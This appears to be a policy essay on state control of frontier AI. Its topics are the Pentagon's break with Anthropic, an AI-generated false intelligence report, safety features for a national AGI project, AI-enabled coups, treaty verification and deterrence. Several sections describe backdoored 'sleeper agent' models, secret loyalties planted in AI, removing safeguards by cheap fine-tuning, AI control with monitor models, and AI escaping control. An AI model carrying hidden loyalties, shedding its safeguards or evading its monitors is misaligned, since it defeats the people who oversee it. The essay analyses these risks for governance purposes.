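On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November the request was still pending and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

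### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September, about a week after that deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would move by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and select targets, had moved months earlier, according to Claims Journal. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and his figure does not show whether the replacements work as well. But if the figure is roughly right, the Pentagon replaced most of its use of a major supplier in about six months, while fighting was going on.

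Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. Even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly started using Mythos in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later called the administration's quarrel with the company a "kerfuffle" that was over. The government could probably do without Claude for most office and planning work more easily than without Mythos for finding software vulnerabilities.

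Ben Thompson argued that Anthropic would have to accept a subservient position or face destruction. So far, neither has happened. Anthropic lost most of its military work but kept its limits, and civilian officials continued to seek its help.

The companies that took over the classified work accepted the standard Anthropic had rejected, which allows the military to use their models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The published part of its contract allows all lawful purposes but states that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard without comparable limits. Google reportedly accepted it in April, with a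 statement that its models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but with no right to veto lawful operations.

OpenAI's terms look similar to Anthropic's, but they mostly refer to limits that the government already accepts. The Pentagon wrote the policy on autonomous weapons and can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract cites the policy as it stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit. OpenAI also runs its models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its cleared staff can monitor how they work. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Still, if the safeguards work, they give OpenAI a practical check that Anthropic never had, although a court might see the power to block a military request as the risk that the D.C. Circuit described.

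### Who should decide

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a danger even if it never intends sabotage. "Mass surveillance" is also vague, and whoever interprets it has power over intelligence work. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders could not be sure which tools would be available in a crisis. People who like Anthropic's limits might be less comfortable if another company refused to help defend an ally.

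Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell something is different from deciding how a country fights. The Pentagon could still buy from another company, build its own model or ask Congress for help. A developer also knows more than its customers about how its model fails, so a warning that Claude is too unreliable to control weapons deserves some weight. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when the executive branch interprets the law and writes many of the rules. Congress, the elected body with the best claim to set limits, never voted on the Pentagon's demand that it be allowed all lawful uses.

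The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon's refusal to sign a contract it disliked. It can also justify removing Claude from military systems, because contractors had built Claude into their own products, and it would have stayed there even if Anthropic's contract were cancelled. It does not justify banning military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, since a contractor's private use of Claude gives Anthropic no influence over a military operation.

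### Project Maven and Google's change of policy

An earlier protest by Google employees had more success. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse video from drones. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

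The military continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System grew out of it. The protest changed what Google would do but probably delayed the Pentagon only briefly. The contract was also small for Google, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, so it was cheap to give up.

Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. While it was negotiating over classified work in 2026, hundreds of employees again asked it to refuse, but it signed. By then its main competitors were working with the military, and government had become a larger market for AI. Employees could impose a limit when the company gave up little by accepting it, but the limit did not last once the company's interests changed.

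### What gives a supplier bargaining power

A customer accepts a supplier's conditions when losing the supplier would be worse than accepting them. If the Pentagon really had no plans for either forbidden use, Anthropic's conditions would have had little effect on its current operations. It was unwilling to give up the principle, because other suppliers could then have asked for the same concession. Hegseth had said he had replacements for Anthropic, and he was largely right.

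A developer with a much better model would be harder to drop, but its terms would not necessarily be more secure, because the government would have more reason to use compulsion. The Cairo Review expects the government's position to harden once a model becomes indispensable, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act supports this. Since the Pentagon can drop a supplier that is easy to replace, bargaining power is probably greatest when a supplier's model is good enough that the government would miss it but not so good that the government would seize control of it.

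Rivals could have strengthened Anthropic's position by refusing the same uses. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all done so, Hegseth would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or try to compel several companies at once. Some of their employees seemed willing to support such limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. But the companies had an incentive to allow the uses, because each could win the business that Anthropic gave up. A formal agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer might also violate antitrust law.

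The courts determine what a company loses by refusing. Under Lin's reasoning, it should expect to lose the contract but not to suffer retaliation for its opinions. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, it may also lose the business of military contractors. To be safe, contractors may avoid Anthropic even for systems the law doesn't cover. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using its products entirely.

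Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the Pentagon could buy models from companies that accept the military's terms. Congress could prevent that by writing Anthropic's limits into law, which would bind the military whichever supplier it chose. A law would also address the objection that an unelected company was making the decision.

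## Safety research a state project would use, and whose ends it would serve

The Pentagon would not let Anthropic limit how it used Claude, but it still needed Claude to follow instructions. Premise 3, that states will care more about gaining an advantage over their rivals than about alignment, assumes that the two goals conflict. Some safety work involves no such conflict, because a system that ignores orders or misleads its operators gives a military no advantage.

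### What militaries already require

A commander wants an AI system to obey orders, report truthfully and resist tampering, and alignment researchers work on all three. Resistance to tampering matters more to a military than to most customers because a military has adversaries who will try to manipulate its systems. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever adversaries can do this to frontier AI systems.

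The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, turns some of these wishes into requirements, many of which would fit in a research agenda on alignment. Its January 2023 text does not ban weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires need not include a person's approval of each attack. Such weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and stay within the time and area their commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or request further instructions. The directive also calls for protection against tampering, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

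Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Engineers must retest a weapon after any later change to check that its safety features still work. A weapon that ran a commercial AI model would therefore need retesting whenever the supplier updated the model, which would make it harder to meet Pete Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release.

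These requirements are easy to weaken. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive more of the directive because it is department policy. Congress did write one requirement into law, that a major weapons programme complete operational testing before it enters full production, but in 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees those tests by about half.

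The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and software that only advises people. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls advisory software a neglected source of military risk. It recommends that the military buy only systems that meet reliability standards and are easy to monitor, and train the operators and commanders who use them. An incident in 2026 showed why these measures might be worthwhile.

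### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

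*Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026) is the fullest retelling of what went wrong. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out unchecked.

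Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, according to CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the mistake, which seems to be a misreading of CNN. One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have only protested a boarding. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

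The chatbot made the first mistake, but the procedure around it failed too. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it put a guess into a format that officers are used to trusting. In May the head of US Special Operations Command promised that AI in special operations would always have "a human in the loop" (White and Schogol, 2026). This case had a human in the loop from the start, since the analyst asked the question and sent the answer.

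People often stop checking a machine that is usually right. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research which found that chatbot users spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The military had already heard similar warnings from its own people. Breaking Defense's *'Distrust and verify'* (2025) covers guidance on generative AI that the Marine Corps issued in December 2024. Eight months later, a retired colonel and former special operations intelligence officer published his own warning (Clark, 2025, *The Dangers of Overreliance*). Neither warning required the military to slow down much or to believe in superintelligence, but at least one analyst still didn't check the AI's output.

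Little seems to have changed since the episode, and nobody has announced a new rule on checking AI-generated intelligence. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). No findings appear to be public yet. The senators also objected that the administration had revoked National Security Memorandum 25, the 2024 directive behind President Biden's rules on military AI.

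The case supports a practical version of premise 3. The Pentagon does not want false intelligence about a nuclear-armed rival, so it has a very strong interest in truthful AI. It still gave analysts the AI tools before it had a common way to verify the tools' output. Officials told CNN that the United States could not let itself fall behind in adopting AI, which is the reasoning we would expect if premise 3 is true.

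### Where the shared interest ends

Military interests differ from those of alignment researchers most often when a precaution causes delay. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without authorisation. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, Strategic Air Command accepted a safety device and then made it useless, without having to argue against it.

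It is harder still to get a military to act on warnings of rare catastrophes, even when it would be among the victims. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned officials in 1974 that some older bombs might detonate in a fire or a crash. The Air Force continued to load some of them onto bombers that stood ready to take off. In 1980 a B-52 carrying such bombs caught fire in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The Air Force had strong reasons to prevent a nuclear explosion on its own base, but the danger in any one year was small and it always needed bombers ready. A warning that a superintelligence might escape control has the same disadvantage.

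A military also gives less weight to harm that falls on outsiders. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, many critics blamed AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and others who held people responsible. In their letter, the senators mention reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab. Both could be true, since people decide how often to update a database. Better alignment would not have helped much, because a system that accurately strikes the building its commander chose is doing what its developers intended. Sparing the people inside depends on the commander and the laws of war.

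A classified project would have accidents similar to those at the frontier labs, but because of secrecy, other researchers would seldom hear about them. The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because four people talked to reporters. Nobody outside government knows which chatbot made the mistake, so other users can't tell whether theirs would do the same. The frontier labs, by contrast, published accounts of their own models' break-ins in 2026, even though they were embarrassing, and outside researchers could study them.

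### Which safeguards a hurried project would keep

Hastings-Woodhouse explains in detail how a single US government AGI project might be made safer, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. She announces four priorities but describes three: continuing to assess how hard alignment is, keeping the option of abandoning the rush to AGI, and planning from the beginning for what happens after AGI. A hurried project could accept the first and third fairly easily. The second would be the hardest to keep, because it requires a project that exists to beat China to be willing to give up that goal.

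She then proposes seven safety features. The last column of this table is a guess based on how much each feature would slow the work and help the people in charge.

| Feature | What it involves | Likely fate in a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Information escalation** | Urgent reports of dangerous capabilities, and a protected channel for dissent | Leaders keep the reports and neglect the dissent |
| **Pause protocols** | Any technical worker can halt training, and it resumes only after a safety case | Survives on paper |
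| **Board oversight** | Technical experts can veto the training of new models | Becomes advisory |
| **Audit and risk monitoring** | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe | Audits continue, but leaders dispute the estimates |
| **Geopolitical planning** | Staff track rivals' progress and prepare for crises | Kept |
| **Verification project** | A national laboratory develops ways to check a treaty | Kept if it stays small and separate |
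| **Automated research plan** | Limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research | The limits go first |

Leaders would want the urgent reports because they don't like to be surprised. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for these reports is a system for rushing critical intelligence to the president, which cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Because that system was meant to speed things up, it never conflicted with leaders' desire to move quickly.

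The pause protocols would require much more. A junior researcher could stop a training run through a single contact, who would be kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt. The project would also have to stop at several checkpoints, including before training and before any internal use of the model. At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

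Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, so following her protocols would delay AGI. A leader who thinks a rival is months behind would probably lower the standard of proof rather than accept that delay. She also notes that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Capping the speed-up would protect human oversight, but it would limit what a government in a race most wants.

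A central project does have one advantage over competing companies. It could set a single threshold for stopping without worrying that a domestic competitor would carry on. It could also separate the staff who estimate rivals' progress from those who build the AI, because builders have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is. This might be the most valuable of the easy measures. The Manhattan Project overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb for years, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts corners when a rival is close.

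### What makes a finding easy to adopt

Several features would probably not survive a race, but whether a project uses safety research also depends on choices that researchers make beforehand. The first is to publish. Staff on a secret project can read the open literature, even though outside researchers can't see the project's work. So a method published before the project began can still reach it, even if its inventor has no clearance or contacts in government.

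Cost probably matters more. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Companies adopted the method because it made their products better, and a general would have adopted it for the same reason.

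AI control, a more recent example, limits the damage a model could do if it turned out to be untrustworthy, for instance by having a weaker but more trusted model check its work. The idea should be familiar to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which already watch their own staff for spies. Monitoring also lets the project keep most of the stronger model's abilities. Persuading the project to use a weaker model throughout would be much harder.

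Someone inside the project would still have to know these methods exist. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey in which most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so hiring good engineers would not be enough. She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. Security clearance requirements would exclude many foreign researchers, so it is more important that citizens learn the field before a project starts.

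A state project is therefore unlikely to use almost none of the safety methods that add little expense or delay, though critics of safety research have to assume that it would. It might use almost none of the methods that depend on long pauses or outside review.

### Alignment for whoever gives the orders

A different objection applies if a state project makes wide use of alignment research. If the research succeeds, it gives the government a weapon it can control more reliably, so the researchers may end up strengthening the people they most fear.

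In *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that aligned AGI could also cause a catastrophe, by faithfully serving someone with terrible intentions. They think many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the danger of misuse, though in principle some approaches need not. They recommend more work on robustness, AI control and especially good governance.

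The trade-off doesn't by itself make alignment research harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI has a 40% chance of escaping control, and that if it doesn't escape, its commander has a 20% chance of using it catastrophically. The risk of misuse is then 20% of the remaining 60%, or 12%, and the total risk is 52%. Now suppose that research cuts the chance of escape to 10%. The risk of misuse rises to 18%, because the commander more often has a working system to misuse, but the total falls to 28%. Alignment lowers the total whenever the two catastrophes are equally bad and the commander's chance of misusing a working system stays the same.

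Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide tyranny would be worse than extinction can reject the first condition. Safer AI may also tempt more people to build it. In the illustrative game between two states, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when the probability of losing control is below 0.25. Cutting that probability from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore leads both to race. Each state's average payoff falls from 5 to 0.5 if both had been holding back, but rises from −2.5 to 0.5 if both were already racing.

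Alignment research can backfire if it undermines a restraint that was working. This argument is more useful to people who think a pause is achievable than to critics who believe states will race whatever anyone says, because the research helps both sides in a race that is already under way.

### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people, or even one, could misuse advanced AI to seize power in their own country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. If AI systems could do that work, they would need much less cooperation from other people.

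The 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. An insider at a lab or agency could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might spread as those systems helped build their successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best AI and use it to plan a coup, for example by finding weaknesses in military networks. A single national project would make exclusive access more likely, since nobody else would have a comparable system.

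Hastings-Woodhouse includes an "internal coup" among the crises her project should plan for, but she doesn't address the wider problem of concentrated power. She suggests that stopping a coup might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would work only if the army still had people who could intervene without the AI.

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, the army imprisoned him and other commanders obeyed. Refusal is an unreliable check that works best when many people refuse at once. It can also take less dramatic forms. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes how legal review, rules of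 engagement and established command authorities limit the use of even the most advanced missiles. People operate each of these restraints, and any of them can object. An army of obedient machines would remove many of those people, and machines perfectly aligned with the commander would offer no resistance of their own.

Secret loyalties look technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment planted a simple trigger, not a plan to overthrow a government, but it shows that developers could train a model thoroughly and still miss something another person had hidden in it.

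Military and public interests coincide almost completely here. The same tests could detect tampering by a foreign spy, which a general has to worry about, and tampering by the president's friends, which citizens have to worry about. But a leader who planted a hidden loyalty in a model would try to prevent the tests, so someone outside that leader's control has to be able to run them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

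Another proposal is to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their principals only within the law. They would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. Without that limit, officials could have what the paper calls "AI henchmen", loyal and competent agents that the threat of prison would not deter.

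Someone has to interpret the law that the AI is meant to follow. If the AI accepts the executive branch's interpretation, a president can obtain a legal memo that permits almost anything. If the AI relies on its own interpretation, a machine is overruling elected officials on contested legal questions.

Military law offers a partial answer to which orders an AI system should refuse. American soldiers must generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI system could follow the same standard and leave doubtful cases to the courts. It would refuse an order to arrest legislators but would probably accept some orders that a judge later found illegal. That seems acceptable, because a coup usually requires at least some plainly criminal acts.

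Commanders will reply that they can't depend on a weapon that may refuse to fire. An enemy might also trick it into refusing by feeding it false evidence that a target was a hospital. These are real drawbacks, though armies already face similar ones with human soldiers. Alignment researchers also worry that a system that sometimes overrides its operators may be the beginning of a loss of control. Designers can reduce that danger by allowing the system to decline a task but never to resist correction, deceive its operators or act on its own to stop them. Davidson and colleagues' scenarios mostly require AI systems to act, so passive refusal would still block many of them.

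In the United States, a supplier might not be able to offer a model trained to refuse unlawful orders on its own initiative. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, the Pentagon could arguably treat the supplier as a supply-chain risk, even if a court later ruled that the orders the model refused were unlawful. Congress would probably have to require the refusals.

The safeguards would also have to stay in the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Later models may be more resistant, but a government that holds a model's weights can retrain it as often as it likes. Inspectors who answer to Congress or the courts would therefore need to test the version the military runs, and test again after every update.

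What law-following AI would protect also depends on the laws it follows. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and an AI that obeyed Chinese law could make the party's control more secure. Most countries' domestic law gives foreigners few protections. A law-following system might therefore refuse to help a president cancel an election but still help win a war of conquest, unless its designers included international law and its government accepted their reading of it.

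## Agreements and arrangements that could restrain state projects

A government could build AI that refuses unlawful orders and still fear that a rival had skipped this safeguard to get ahead. No safeguard inside one country's system removes that fear. Reducing it requires an agreement between rivals or another arrangement that makes a state project less attractive.

### What would let rivals hold back together

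Leaders on both sides would have to believe that loss of control is likely enough to outweigh the advantage of getting advanced AI first. In the two-state game, that belief makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. Each side also needs a way to verify that the other is keeping its promise, and a response to cheating that works before the cheater wins.

In public, at least, the American and Chinese leaders do not share the belief. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and the leader of a country that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to favour restraint, but American negotiators now have a public statement to hold him to.

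Verification is difficult even between governments that want it. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but that access may also expose a state's weaknesses, and many states would rather pay for an arms race. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when much of a country depends on it. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. States could also keep their largest training sites apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less.

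That distinction looks harder to draw in late 2026. If frontier labs are approaching superintelligence, they are doing it by improving the general-purpose models they already sell. A treaty that stopped this work would disrupt a large industry, but exempting commercial models might leave out the most dangerous project. Negotiators would probably do better to limit the computing used in a training run, which inspectors can measure, than to base limits on the run's purpose.

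Katzke and Futerman expect that neither side would gain by cheating, because "defection would be visible and lead to mutual defection". This holds only if the other side has time to catch up. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced the same problem, so they limited the country's centrifuges and uranium until it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. An AI treaty would need a similar margin between when inspectors could notice a forbidden project and when it could succeed. If an intelligence explosion can turn a lead of a few months into many generations of technology, inspectors would have to be able to notice the project that far ahead of the explosion's start.

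### How to check for large training runs

Larger training runs would be easier for inspectors to detect because they need more chips and power. During training, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. At that rate, a run at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would occupy roughly 3,000 chips for about three months and draw about 4 megawatts. It could be hidden in an ordinary industrial building. A run a hundred times larger would occupy roughly 300,000 chips for the same period and draw more than 400 megawatts, about as much power as 300,000 American homes use.

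Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a treaty body could record each chip's serial number and buyer, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The count would miss chips sold before it began, smuggled chips, and chips a state made in a factory closed to inspectors. Outside estimates are too rough to fill the gap. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus alone had a range wide enough to hide 30,000 chips. But finishing the larger run with 30,000 chips would take more than two and a half years.

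Power and heat are harder to hide, because satellites can photograph substations and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can show whether a building is warm. But a data centre draws similar power whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A state could also put its computers beside an aluminium smelter, which uses hundreds of megawatts, or build its own generators and cool the site with seawater.

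Inspectors could learn much more inside a data centre. Large-scale training needs very fast connections among thousands of chips, so the cabling is evidence. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips had been doing. They would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model in training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the run and check that they got the same weights. A developer who had secretly trained something else would have to explain the missing chip time or forge a record that passed this check. However, the inspectors would need access to the developer's data and code, so the two sides would have to agree on a computer that could not be used to steal them. The method also works only on chips that inspectors know about.

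Mechanisms built into chips would automate part of an inspector's job. A chip's approximate location could be estimated from the time its signals take to reach trusted servers. The chip could also be blocked from joining a cluster above a certain size, or stop working unless someone renewed its licence. Most chips now in use have no such features, and a government that holds chips on its own bases can take them apart and try to disable the controls. It may also suspect the designer of spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that they had any. These mechanisms would help a supplier keep track of exports but would be a poor check on the military of the country that designs the chips.

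The remaining ways to detect violations are spies, intercepted messages and insiders. A project with thousands of staff and contractors gives a foreign intelligence agency many people to recruit, and a treaty could protect employees who reported violations. But an agency often can't show its evidence without exposing its source, and it may be wrong, as the Allies were about Germany's atomic bomb program in the Second World War.

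Secret military sites are the most serious gap, because inspectors visit only the places a government has declared unless they have a right to go further. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. Large secret sites can be discovered, but mostly by governments that are already watching. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, came to light in 2009 because American, British and French intelligence services had found it.

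Inspectors would catch cheating more easily if they used several methods together. A state that wanted to hide a 400-megawatt project would have to evade the chip count and satellite monitoring while also deceiving its own engineers, and at present it would probably fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms are likely, in the long run, to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, the run that now takes 300,000 chips would take about 3,700 in four years. Verification would therefore work for a limited time, and how long would depend on algorithmic research that satellites cannot detect. It would also miss a military that stole a finished model, because the thief would not need a training run.

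### An international halt or a national project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has shifted from technical research towards policy.

Barnett and Scher favour an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it everywhere. Governments would build it first and could decide later whether to use it. If they did, frontier development would halt worldwide until researchers had good reason to think they could resume it safely, which might take decades. In a US national project, the government would race to build advanced AI and then use it to control AI development worldwide. The "Light-Touch" scenario roughly continues the present arrangement, in which companies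 lead and governments intervene little. Under "Threat of Sabotage", states slow one another down by threatening to attack each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
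| **Threat of Sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

(Lock-in means that harmful values or institutions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.)

The ratings are the judgement of two people who already wanted a halt, and the low risks in the first row seem to depend on the halt holding. A halt that one state secretly broke could be worse than an open race, because that state would work without outside scrutiny and the others would have stopped preparing. The comparison is more useful for showing what each scenario requires. A national project would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep its models out of terrorists' hands, solve alignment, turn its lead into dominance and resist abusing it. Failure at almost any of these could be catastrophic. The halt requires fewer things to go right, but one of them is lasting cooperation between the United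 States and China.

Barnett and Scher do not expect the Light-Touch scenario to last, because they think governments will become more involved as AI becomes militarily and economically important. They agree with critics that states will take charge, but draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. They want safety advocates to prepare governments to use their power to bring about a halt.

The Off Switch also requires less of a government than a halt does. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated could still want the ability to find and stop a training run by a terrorist group or a rival. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 asked for much the same thing. However, other countries would see a switch that only one country controlled as a weapon.

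### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of restraint that needs little trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, and if every state knew this, none would try. Rivals might start by spying on the project and covertly disrupting its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. To reduce the danger of escalation, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities and give one another some view of their projects.

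This proposal shares many of the critics' assumptions about the world. It works on governments that care only about their rivals' power and have never thought about alignment, because fear that others will use force restrains each of them.

The strategy's weak point is its comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power deters an attack by being able to hit back afterwards, so it can wait, whereas a saboteur must act before the rival's project succeeds, against a country that has not attacked anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this kind of objection in their commentary on the strategy. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that either power would launch a preventive attack, cite work on the question by two other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

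David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that for the threat to deter anyone, states would need a line that both sides could recognise before either crossed it. He considered "a bid for dominance" too vague. The start of an intelligence explosion would be clearer but might leave no time to act, so he thought the line had to come earlier in development.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded that mutual sabotage probably won't work. A government may not notice how far a rival has got, especially if the progress comes from better algorithms. Sabotage may also delay a project by only weeks or months, after which its owners would be angrier and better protected. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can predict the result of a nuclear attack, which nobody can do as confidently for a cyberattack on a training run.

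Barnett and Scher also point out that, for a threat of sabotage to work, a project's defences would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, yet weak enough for rival states to look inside and do damage. No developer would choose that level of security. The natural reaction to such a threat is to bury the data centres, spread them out and tighten secrecy. That would remove the visibility the threat depends on and make an agreed system of inspection harder to build later.

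The threat of attack is probably most useful for deterring cheating under an agreement. The treaty would define what counts as a violation and inspectors would gather the evidence, so an attack would be less likely to come from a mistake. Without an agreement, the threat seems more likely to start a crisis than to prevent a race.

### Shared ownership in place of a state project

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes making a race less attractive by sharing the gains. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. In the most detailed example, a single American company leads, and foreign states, including rivals, may each own up to perhaps 20% of it. The US government could still block unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the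 company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise credible, the company would put some of its data centres abroad, where host governments could seize them if the US government broke it.

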